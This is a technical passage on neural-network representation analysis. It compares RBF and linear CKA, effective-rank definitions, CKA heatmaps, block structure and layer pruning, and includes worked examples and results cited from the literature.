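At the other extreme, RBF CKA turns into linear CKA. Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves this with a series expansion. For small u, e^(−u) = 1 − u + O(u²). Let D be the table of squared distances between states, measured in units of the median distance. Then

K = 11ᵀ − D/(2σ²) + O(1/σ⁴)

For large σ, every entry is close to 1, and the information about the examples is in a small correction. Centring removes the constant, because H1 = 0. The identity HDH = −2HXXᵀH, which also connects CKA with representational similarity analysis, then gives

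HKH = HXXᵀH/σ² + O(1/σ⁴)

The leading term is the centred linear Gram matrix divided by σ². The factor 1/σ² appears in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, so it cancels. The remaining terms are smaller than the leading term by a factor of order 1/σ², so RBF CKA differs from linear CKA by O(1/σ²). Alvarez proves this for one RBF kernel paired with any fixed kernel, then extends it to two RBF kernels.

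For X and Y, RBF CKA differs from linear CKA by 0.00145 at σ = 2, 0.00038 at σ = 4 and 0.00009 at σ = 8. The difference falls by a factor of about four each time the bandwidth σ doubles.

Without centring, the constant term would dominate as the bandwidth grows, and the score would tend to 1 for any two layers. Alvarez shows that the uncentred RBF score need not approach the linear one, using two examples whose states are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one layer and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. Each layer has a single distance, which the median heuristic scales to 1, so the uncentred RBF score is 1 at every bandwidth. The uncentred linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80.

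### Eccentricity and the room for nonlinear effects

How large σ must be for the approximation to hold depends on the largest distance in the data. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ as the largest distance between two examples divided by the median distance, taking whichever layer gives the higher value:

ρ = max(diam(X)/d_X, diam(Y)/d_Y)

No exponent in either kernel exceeds ρ²/(2σ²) in magnitude. Alvarez uses this to show that RBF and linear CKA differ by at most C(ρ/σ)² when σ is at least ρ/2, where the constant C does not depend on the data. The practical advice is to choose σ below ρ if the kernel is meant to capture nonlinear structure.

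In high dimensions, this leaves few useful bandwidths. The squared distance between two states is a sum over all neurons, and if the neurons vary independently, their fluctuations largely average out. For Gaussian states with 1,000 independent entries of equal variance, distances vary by only about 2% around their mean, so ρ is close to 1. The exponential is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the similarities between different examples carry nearly the same information as in the linear kernel. The diagonal entries are an exception because the distance from a state to itself is always 0. Reducing σ shrinks the other entries relative to the diagonal, which pushes the score towards the trivial value of 1 before nonlinear structure can affect it much.

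The neurons of a trained network are correlated, so real distances concentrate less than this. Alvarez trained small fully connected networks on 12 data sets and compared their first and last hidden layers. On a set of handwritten digits, the median ρ fell from 3.3 at width 16 to 1.9 at width 1,024. On another data set it rose from 15 to 25, because eight of the 2,001 examples moved further from the rest as width increased. Because ρ depends on the largest distance, a few outliers can raise it even when almost all pairs are in the linear regime.

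In these experiments, the gap between the two kernels' CKA scores shrank at the predicted rate of 1/σ². The gap exceeded 20% of the linear score on several classification data sets at σ = 0.25 or below. In networks with two hidden layers, the average gap stayed under 10% from σ = 1 upwards, but a network with three hidden layers trained on tic-tac-toe positions had a gap of about 44% at σ = 1 and an eccentricity of 4.2. Its gap at σ = 1/16 was seven times the linear score. Much of that probably reflects the drift towards 1, which is most visible when linear CKA is low, so a large gap does not by itself show that two layers share nonlinear structure.

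### Does the kernel matter in practice?

Kornblith and colleagues reported that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default. In their layer-matching test, the convolutional networks support this except at the smallest bandwidth. The Transformer encoders do not:

| Kernel | CNNs, % correct | Transformers, after layer norm | After channel scaling | After attention or feedforward | After residual connection |
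|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

After the residual connection, where linear CKA fell well behind CCA, an RBF kernel with σ = 0.4 did better than both. Linear CKA therefore did poorly on these states more because of its kernel than because of CKA itself. One plausible reason is that a few large directions dominate the dot products, whereas the RBF kernel limits how much any distant pair can contribute. But halving σ to 0.2 removes almost all of the advantage, so anyone who tried only that bandwidth would have concluded that the kernel made no difference.

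*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tested whether pairs of models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another, using 64 vision models. The results at σ = 0.4 closely followed those of linear CKA, while those at σ = 0.2 did so much less. The main finding, that the training objective matters more than architecture or size, held when the kernel changed, but some of the finer ones did not. With the linear kernel, similarities among models trained on ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) were more consistent across datasets than those among models trained on ImageNet-21k (nearly 22,000 classes), but at σ = 0.2 the order was reversed. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that distinguishing so many fine-grained classes requires detail that shows up mainly in local similarities.

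Artificial data make it easier to say which answer is right. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) placed 1,000 points along a spiral and the same points, in the same order, along an S-shaped curve. Each point keeps its neighbours, but the distances between far-apart points change completely. RBF CKA gave a low score with σ at the median but recovered the match with a smaller bandwidth. The smaller bandwidth also tracked five concentric rings better as they merged one by one into a single ring.

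A local kernel is not always better. Islam and colleagues also ran a benchmark of six tests for similarity measures on trained networks, in which ordinary RBF CKA ranked best on language models, while kernels restricted to nearest neighbours did better on vision models. The choice between a linear and an RBF kernel sometimes makes little difference. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, Gröger and colleagues found that uncalibrated similarity correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.83 for RBF CKA.

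The claim that the kernel hardly matters thus applies mostly to wide bandwidths, where Alvarez's theorem makes agreement between RBF and linear CKA almost inevitable. Papers sometimes check robustness by repeating a linear analysis with an RBF kernel at the median distance, but for high-dimensional states this nearly repeats the same measurement. A bandwidth of around 0.4 is a more demanding check, though the results on Transformers and vision models show that no single value is reliable.

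### Reporting a bandwidth sweep

It is safer to report scores for a range of bandwidths, from about 0.1 to well above ρ, with linear CKA as the end point and the shuffled average beside each score. For X and Y, whose eccentricity is 1.05, the sweep looks like this:

| σ (multiple of the median) | CKA | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.579 |
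| 1 | 0.993 | 0.428 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.408 |
| Linear | 0.988 | 0.407 |

The bottom rows are a check on the code. If the scores do not approach linear CKA as σ grows, the code has a bug, and a likely one is missing centring. In the top rows, the shuffled average is as high as the score, so the score carries no information about the layers. The shuffled average is high at every bandwidth because there are only four examples. With thousands of examples it is usually much lower at moderate bandwidths, but it still approaches 1 as σ goes to 0 if the states are distinct.

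Readers also need the exact kernel formula, the number of examples, the HSIC estimator and the value of ρ for each comparison. They need to know whether each layer had its own median and whether the median included the zero distances from examples to themselves. Including these zeros makes little difference with thousands of examples but can change σ noticeably with a handful.

Researchers should set the range of bandwidths before looking at the scores. Gröger and colleagues show that reporting the highest score among many pairs of layers inflates similarity even between unrelated models, and picking the best of several bandwidths has the same effect. Their remedy also works for bandwidths. It involves shuffling the rows at least 200 times, making the same selection each time, and comparing the reported maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data. The Gram matrices need computing only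 once per bandwidth, since a shuffle just reorders their rows and columns.

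## Singular-value decay and definitions of effective rank

The CKA of shuffled data depends on how many directions the hidden states use. The participation ratio is one of several common ways to count these directions, and the counts can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same hidden states. They all summarise the singular values of the activation matrix, so it is best to look at the whole spectrum first.

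### Plotting the spectrum

A spectrum plot shows the singular values in descending order, divided by either the largest value or their sum. For example, if a layer's centred activation matrix has singular values (10, 1, 1, 1), dividing by the largest gives (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and dividing by the sum gives (0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08). On a logarithmic vertical axis, the choice of divisor only shifts the curve up or down.

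The divisor matters more when one plot contains several layers. If each layer's singular values are divided by the largest one, all curves start at 1. But if the largest value doubles in a later layer, the others appear to halve even if they haven't changed. If the values are divided by their sum instead, a perfectly even spectrum of d values lies at 1/d, so wider layers start lower.

On a linear axis, anything below about 1% of the largest value looks like zero, even if there are hundreds of such values. A logarithmic axis makes them visible but also exaggerates their importance, because a direction with 1% of the largest singular value has only 0.01% as much variance. Some shapes are easy to recognise:

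- **A cliff.** The curve is fairly flat and then drops by several orders of magnitude. The states lie almost entirely in a subspace, and the position of the drop gives its dimension. What comes after the drop may be noise or rounding error, since 32-bit arithmetic resolves little below a ten-millionth of the largest value.
- **A power-law tail.** The values fall as σᵢ ∝ i⁻ᵃ, which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. (An exponential decay is straight if only the vertical axis is.) There is no natural place to stop counting.
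- **One dominant value.** A wide gap separates the first value from the rest. The cause may be a few neurons with extreme activations or, if nobody centred the matrix, the mean state.

### Reducing the spectrum to one number

In a tutorial on effective dimensionality, Del Giudice (2020) describes the aim as finding the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, that number is k. Definitions of effective rank differ in how they treat uneven spectra.

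Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of the rank that varies continuously, so that numerical methods could minimise it. They divide each singular value by the sum, treat the results as probabilities and take the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For (10, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 10/13 and three times 1/13. Each of the four values contributes about 0.20 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.794, and e^0.794 ≈ 2.21. This effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank. It does not change if all states are rotated or multiplied by the same factor, so it has the same invariances as linear CKA.

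The variance along a direction is proportional to σᵢ², so one can also use the shares qᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ². The four shares are then 100/103, 1/103, 1/103 and 1/103, and the same entropy formula gives an effective rank of 1.18. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of brain recordings, computes effective rank this way from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) use the unsquared singular values for the hidden states of small transformers, with each token as a row of the matrix.

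Either version can be justified by the original definition. Roy and Vetterli's introductory example is a covariance matrix, whose singular values are already variances. Their formula gives 1.18 for the covariance matrix of the hidden states and 2.21 for the activation matrix. They also interpret effective rank as the average number of significant coefficients per vector in an expansion of products of many independent random vectors. That result uses shares of variance, which favours the squared version for hidden states.

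The participation ratio uses the squared values without an entropy:

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ = 103²/10,003 ≈ 1.06

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls this quantity the effective rank and explains it as the exact rank, reduced when the non-zero squared singular values are uneven. If these r values have mean μ and variance s², then PR = r/(1 + s²/μ²). PR also takes little extra computation, because linear CKA already requires Σσᵢ⁴ = ‖XᵀX‖².

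The stable rank divides the total variance by that of the largest direction:

stable rank = Σσᵢ²/σ₁² = 103/100 = 1.03

It is therefore the reciprocal of the first direction's share of the variance and does not depend on how the rest is distributed.

Another approach is to count the leading directions needed to reach a fixed share of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. In the example, the first direction has 97.1% of the energy, the first two have 98.1% and the first three have 99.03%, so the count at a 99% threshold is 3. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) uses this threshold. *KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses 95% for recurrent networks, a threshold that gives a count of 1 in the example.

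Another definition of effective rank counts the singular values that exceed some fraction of the largest. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) set this fraction to 10⁻⁵ by default, which gives an effective rank of 4. They cite Roy and Vetterli for the term "effective rank".

| Definition | Formula | (10, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of σᵢ > 0 | 4 |
| Entropy, unsquared | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.21 |
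| Entropy, squared | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 1.03 |
| 99% energy count | smallest k with q₁ + … + q_k ≥ 0.99 | 3 |

The first five rows come in the same order for every spectrum, apart from ties. The exact rank, the squared entropy, the participation ratio and the stable rank belong to one family, (Σqᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a)), with a equal to 0, 1, 2 and infinity respectively (1 and infinity are limits). Increasing a gives more weight to the largest shares and never raises the result. The unsquared shares are more even than the squared ones, so their entropy is at least as high. The energy count has no fixed place in this order.

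### How far the definitions diverge

With only four singular values, the definitions cannot differ by much. Real layers have hundreds or thousands. The next table applies the definitions to three artificial spectra of 1,000 values each:

- cliff: 20 values of 1, then 980 values of 0.001
- power law: σᵢ = 1/√i
- dominant value: one value of 100, then 999 values of 1

| Definition | Cliff | Power law | Dominant value |
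|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, unsquared | 29 | 787 | 723 |
| Entropy, squared | 20 | 180 | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | 20 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Stable rank | 20 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 99% energy count | 20 | 928 | 891 |

The definitions give similar effective ranks for the cliff spectrum, except for the unsquared entropy, which is too high because it is sensitive to 980 values that together hold 0.005% of the variance. For the spectrum with one dominant value, the results range from 1.1 to 891, all of them valid. One direction has 91% of the variance, and the other 999 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is useful for finding where most of the variance lies, but the task may depend on the other 999 directions.

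The choice of definition can also change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained language models of three sizes and varied the width of the feedforward networks from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They computed two effective ranks from the same feedforward activations. The squared entropy grew almost in proportion to the width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. The participation ratio grew with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60, and its fits were much noisier. Doubling the width raised the first measure by about 80 to 110% and the second by 30 to 50%. Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance. From the squared entropy alone, they could have concluded that the model uses nearly all of the added width, and from the participation ratio alone, that it wastes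 much of it.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the diversity of language models' answers, also reports both and attributes their disagreement to the same cause, entropy's greater sensitivity to a heavy tail.

Even the direction of a change can depend on the definition. Suppose the spectrum goes from (10, 1, 1, 1) in one layer to (7, 7, 0, 0) in the next. Here is what six papers would report, all under the name "effective rank":

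| Source | Definition | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggi-Mani and Rish | entropy, unsquared | 2.21 | 2 |
| *NeuroLens* | entropy, squared | 1.18 | 2 |
| *Differential Functionalism* | participation ratio | 1.06 | 2 |
| Hazelden and colleagues | 95% energy count | 1 | 2 |
| Manna and colleagues | 99% energy count | 3 | 2 |
| Fu and colleagues | values above 10⁻⁵ of the largest | 4 | 2 |

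The effective rank would fall under three of these definitions and rise under three others. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition, including whether they square the singular values and where they set any threshold.

Some papers also divide the effective rank by its maximum. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) examines how the keys and values that two looped models store for attention vary from one loop to the next. The normalised effective rank of this variation is about 0.61 to 0.63, but a single direction has roughly 60% of the energy, so the stable rank is only about 1.7. The paper describes the variation as "low-rank, not collapsed", which fits both the low stable rank and the fairly high normalised effective rank.

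Reporting several definitions together is a sensible precaution. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) uses an energy count as its main measure but adds the entropy and the stable rank, because any energy threshold is arbitrary. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) require, for collapse during training, a stable rank of at most 1.05 both at its lowest point and at the end, and an unsquared entropy rank of at most 1.5 at the end. A layer with the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1) would meet the stable-rank condition but not the entropy-rank condition.

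Of Gowda and Mittal's 4,084 small networks, 1,106 met both conditions of the criterion, and only 0.9% of these reached a training loss below 0.001. Among the networks that kept a low rank but did not meet the criterion, 41% reached that loss. This second group had a somewhat higher average stable rank (1.17 versus 1.00), so the comparison does not isolate the entropy condition's contribution.

The condition number, σ₁ divided by the smallest singular value, is a poor substitute for any of these measures. If the last value in (10, 1, 1, 1) falls to 0.001, the condition number rises from 10 to 10,000, while the participation ratio falls only from 1.06 to 1.04. When Fu and colleagues recomputed their measures on resampled data, the confidence interval for the condition number spanned two orders of magnitude.

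### Hidden states and weight matrices

Papers report effective ranks for both weight matrices and hidden states. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the participation ratio for both, but defines it from the centred covariance matrix for hidden states and directly from the singular values for weights.

The spectrum of a weight matrix W describes how strongly the layer would respond to inputs in any possible direction, while the spectrum of the activation matrix X describes the directions in which the network's activations actually differ. In a linear layer, the rank of the output XW is at most the smaller of the ranks of X and W. For example, if all the inputs lie on a line, the outputs do too, whatever the rank of W.

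Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-rank hidden states, because a nonlinearity can raise the rank. The states (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0) form a matrix of rank 1, but a ReLU turns them into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which form a matrix of rank 2. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) reports the same effect in a trained network. When all but the first 100 singular values were set to zero just before the nonlinearity, the matrix after it had full rank. The first 100 directions still explained 94% of the variance, so the change was smaller than the exact rank suggests. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) notes that the ranks of weights, gradients and activations are closely linked in deep linear networks, but that nonlinearities break this simple link.

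Hidden states often have a narrower spectrum than weights. *Lillama* (2024) finds that transformer activations are closer to low rank than the weights and uses this to compress models, choosing small matrices that reproduce a layer's outputs instead of its weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the hidden representations of several Llama and T5 models have low effective ranks and tails of near-zero singular values.

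*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) reports effective ranks for both weights and hidden states in a looped model. At every iteration, a projection combines the current state with the output of the prelude. The two halves of its weight matrix have effective ranks of 1,002.9 and 1,004.3, out of a possible 1,024. The effective rank of the hidden states, given as a fraction, is 0.546 before the loop and reaches 0.635 by the third iteration. This increase could not be detected from the spectrum of the weights, which are the same at every iteration. Hegazy and colleagues give no formula alongside these figures, so the figures are hard to compare with results for other models.

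Manna and colleagues tracked the attention weights of a small language model through training. The 99% energy count fell from about 590, out of a possible 768, to between 550 and 575. They interpret the decline as normal specialisation and the high final values as evidence against rank collapse. The starting value is consistent with noise, since random-matrix theory predicts a count of about 592 for a 768-by-768 matrix of independent random entries. The count remains close to that level after training, which is good evidence that the weight matrices have not become degenerate, but the hidden states passing through them could still occupy far fewer directions.

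### CAST and the rank of a layer's map

Fu and colleagues' *CAST* measures something else again. They collect the hidden states of 2,000 Wikipedia sequences at successive layers, centre them and estimate the linear map T that best turns one layer's states into the next's:

T = X⁺Y

X and Y are the centred activation matrices, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which gives the least-squares solution. The reported effective rank is that of T.

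In GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 entries, this rank is 740 at layer 1, drops to 323 at layer 3 and rises to 756 at layer 11. Two other decoder models, a Llama and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, show a milder dip. RoBERTa, an encoder that reads text in both directions, keeps a high rank throughout. Fu and colleagues conclude that decoders compress information in their middle layers and then expand it for the prediction.

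The dip in GPT-2 does not depend on their unusual definition. They also report the entropy of T's unsquared singular values. The exponential of this entropy is Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which goes from about 646 to 321 to 713 at the same three layers. The depth of the dip depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate analysis with fewer sequences, the count at layer 3 was 64 at a threshold of 10⁻¹ and 507 at 10⁻⁸, while the first two layers stayed near 764.

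The effective rank also depends on how T is estimated. In one comparison, the pseudoinverse gave an effective rank of 43.9 and ridge regression, which penalises large entries in T, gave 86.8. Fu and colleagues prefer the pseudoinverse because it has the smallest reconstruction error. But the pseudoinverse gives the unpenalised least-squares fit, which always has the smallest error on the data used for fitting, so a smaller error doesn't make its rank more trustworthy. The linear map also fits later layers less well. If the residuals reported for GPT-2 are percentages, the error grows from 9% of the output's size at layer 1 to 38% at layer 11, so the rank recovers where a linear map describes the layer worst.

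The effective rank of T can fall without the hidden states occupying fewer directions. Suppose the states have singular values (10, 1, 1, 1). If a layer leaves them unchanged, T is the identity and has an effective rank of 4 by every definition, although the participation ratio of the states is 1.06. If the layer shrinks the first direction to the size of the others, the participation ratio of the states rises to 4, while that of T is only 3.02. The two measures differ because T describes how a layer changes the differences between states, and the spectrum of the states describes how large those differences are.

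Fu and colleagues then repeat the analysis in an RBF feature space. They replace each state with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random projections of the state. The dot products of these feature vectors approximate an RBF kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance. A linear map between the features of successive layers can represent some nonlinear changes to the states. The effective rank of this map stays high at all depths, including the layers where the ordinary rank dips. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence of rich nonlinear structure that the linear analysis misses.

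A high rank is hard to avoid in this space. The Gram matrix of an RBF kernel has full rank for any set of distinct states, even if they all lie on a line. The effective rank also grew with the number of random features, from 49 with 50 features to 4,725 with 10,000. GPT-2's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so most of those 4,725 must be independent nonlinear functions of the state rather than directions in the space of hidden states. The analysis cannot find more of these functions than there are random features.

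The two results are therefore compatible. The linear rank suggests that the best linear approximation to GPT-2's middle layers preserves fewer directions than the approximations to the first and last layers. The rank in RBF space would drop if a layer merged most states into a few points, so its high value is evidence against such merging. A high value cannot show that the middle layers preserve everything, because the rank could still be high if a layer squeezed states onto a curve.

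Neither result shows whether the hidden states themselves have a narrower spectrum in the middle of the network. Fu and colleagues also analysed the hidden states directly, using a method called DirectProbe. In GPT-2, they found the strongest concentration along a few directions in the early layers, whereas the rank of T is lowest in the middle layers.

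## Similar layers in ordinary deep networks

Researchers usually look for redundant depth in a network whose layers all have their own weights by computing CKA between every pair of layers and plotting the scores as a heatmap. Both axes run from input to output, and the cell in row i and column j holds the score for layers i and j on the same examples. The heatmap is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1, so a 32-layer network has 496 distinct scores off the diagonal.

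### Reading a CKA heatmap

Heatmaps mostly combine gradual drift, blocks and grids. The difference is visible along a single row. Here are invented scores between the first of five layers and each of the others:

| Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Block | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Grid | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

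With drift, small changes add up from layer to layer, so the similarity heatmap has a bright band along the diagonal. A block appears as a bright square because all the layers in some range resemble one another. Layers 1 and 2 have the same score in both cases, so you can't distinguish a block from drift by comparing only neighbouring layers.

A grid pattern in a similarity heatmap usually comes from the architecture. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. Kornblith and colleagues found that in a ResNet-62 trained on CIFAR-10, the states after these additions resemble each other, while the states inside the blocks do not. A heatmap that alternates between the two kinds of state therefore looks like a checkerboard. Because this pattern comes from where the states were taken, it is not evidence about whether the network is making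 progress.

### A network with too many layers

The same 2019 paper gives good evidence of stagnation in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the network's layers 2, 4 or 8 times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. At 8 times the depth, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, as measured by linear CKA.

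This heatmap could mean that the later layers had stopped contributing, or that they were improving a small direction that barely affects CKA. To distinguish these possibilities, Kornblith and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the states of each layer. Accuracy rose progressively through the layers of the shallower networks, but in the deepest network it stopped rising less than halfway through.

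The linear classifier's results support the conclusion that the later layers did not refine the representation, and the shallower networks' higher accuracy shows that there was still room for improvement. Without these two results, the similarity between layers could also mean that the network had finished its task by the midpoint. A linear classifier cannot detect progress that only a nonlinear readout could use, but this is a minor concern here because image classifiers normally apply a linear readout to their last hidden layer.

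### Blocks and dominant data points

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found large bright squares in the heatmaps of many ResNets, which they called block structure. They trained networks with depths from 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width. The squares appeared in the deepest and widest networks, mostly in the last two of the three stages. With less training data, narrower networks also developed squares, so the cause seems to be a network's size relative to its training data.

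Some of these layers looked redundant. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer hardly improved from one layer to the next inside the square, and deleting residual blocks from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy. In networks without block structure, the classifiers' accuracy rose steadily with depth, and deleting blocks lowered test accuracy more. The extra depth also brought little benefit overall. ResNet-44, which has no block structure, reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-110, which has it, reached 94.3%.

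Within a square of similar layers, one shared principal component accounted for most of the variance. Linear CKA between two such layers is then roughly the squared cosine between their first components. Removing the shared component from the states almost eliminated the squares. The layers were still active, since their ReLUs switched on and off about as often as those elsewhere in the network.

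In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the component to a small group of images. They measured how far each test image extends along it. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with these large values, called dominant data points, shared a background color, which was blue in one ResNet-164 and white in another trained from different random weights. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect.

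Leaving these images out of the CKA computation tested whether they caused the block structure. In three training runs of ResNet-164, removing the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the block structure. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether this was specific to the linear kernel. They compared a ResNet-38 of standard width, a ResNet-38 ten times as wide and a ResNet-164, using CKA with eight kernels: linear, cosine, and RBF with σ at 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the median distance. The standard-width ResNet-38 has no block structure, and its heatmaps looked similar under every kernel. In the two larger networks, the heatmaps differed considerably between kernels, and the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks.

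Dominant images have huge dot products with each other, so they dominate the linear Gram matrix. The cosine kernel ignores length, and under it the images form two groups, each internally similar. Under the RBF kernel, each dominant image is far from every other image, including the other dominant ones, which point the same way but differ in length. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images, no large blocks remained under any of the kernels. For the wide network, they removed up to 20% of the images, since 14 in a sample of 128 were dominant.

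A bright square in these networks therefore means that the layers preserve the contrast between a few unusual images and all the others, though they may still change the states of most images. The classifier and deletion results from 2020 remain valid because they depend on how many images the network classifies correctly. Some layers in the squares may well be redundant, but the heatmap is poor evidence of that.

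Block structure also does not seem to matter much for performance. Nguyen and colleagues penalized networks during training whenever the first principal component held more than 20% of a layer's variance, which eliminated the blocks. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 94.5% for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, and from 74.0% to 75.2% for ResNet-224 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They warn that the penalty may have other effects, so these small gains may not come from removing the blocks.

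### Similar layers in language models

The transformer architecture tends to make late layers similar. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) cites an explanation from Sun and colleagues (2025) for models that normalise each block's input. The residual stream grows with depth, so each block's update becomes small relative to the state it is added to. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a state of length 20 by only 3 degrees. Late layers therefore pass their input through almost unchanged.

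Usama and Jung computed full linear CKA heatmaps for 13 language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 512 text samples and mean pooling. They describe an early phase, a large middle block of similar layers and a late phase. How many pairs of layers have a CKA of at least 0.8 varies greatly between models:

| Model | Layers | Neighbouring pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) |
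| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 128 of 595 (22%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) |

Usama and Jung emphasise that similar pairs of distant layers outnumber similar pairs of neighbouring layers by a factor of 3.6 to 15.9. Much of this difference arises because there are more distant pairs to count. A model with 36 layers has 17 times as many non-neighbouring pairs as neighbouring ones. A given pair of neighbours is more likely to be similar than a given distant pair, but the counts show that high similarity can extend over most of a model's depth.

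In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between model families. In an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was nearly uniform except at the first and last layers, while Qwen3-4B had several compartments with clear boundaries. They averaged each layer's states into only 32 rows before computing CKA. Using so few rows tends to inflate the scores, so the contrast between the models is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

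Researchers still read such heatmaps as evidence about what the layers contribute. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on either a small set of high-value images or a larger set of low-value ones. The late layers were more alike in the classifiers trained on the small set, and Liu and colleagues conclude that successive layers "contribute limited additional feature refinement". However, they had chosen the set sizes so that both kinds of classifier would reach about the same accuracy (48.0% and 48.1% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18). The late layers may have added little, but the classifiers with more similar layers were not less accurate.

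### Can similar layers be removed?

If similar layers are redundant, removing them should cause little loss in performance. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) includes a baseline that explicitly treats high CKA between two consecutive layers as evidence that the second is redundant given the first.

Removing a layer feeds its input straight to the next layer. This is harmless if the layer's input and output are nearly the same vectors, or if the difference between them barely affects the network's output. A high CKA between the input and output guarantees neither, because rotations don't change CKA and directions with low variance contribute little to it.

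Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested the assumption on seven language models. They removed the two, three or four consecutive layers with either the highest or the lowest CKA, then measured perplexity without retraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Full model | Two layers, highest CKA | Two layers, lowest CKA | Four layers, highest CKA | Four layers, lowest CKA |
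|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 68.2 | 139.4 | 126.5 | 23,693.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 | 38.8 | 785.4 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 | 183.4 | 2,866.1 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 49.9 | 34.8 |

In Pythia and OLMo, CKA is useful for identifying the layers whose removal does the least damage. Its rank correlation with perplexity after removal lies between −0.44 and −0.81. This may be partly because it protects the earliest layers, which are often both the least similar and the most harmful to remove. In Amber the correlation is close to zero, and removing the most similar layers does more harm than removing the least similar ones.

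Removing the two most similar layers raised perplexity by at least 65% in all seven models, so removal harms performance even where the ranking works.

Kim and Lim also measured how much one layer's work depends on another's. If g_i(h) is the update that layer i adds to state h, the dependence of a later layer j on layer i is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

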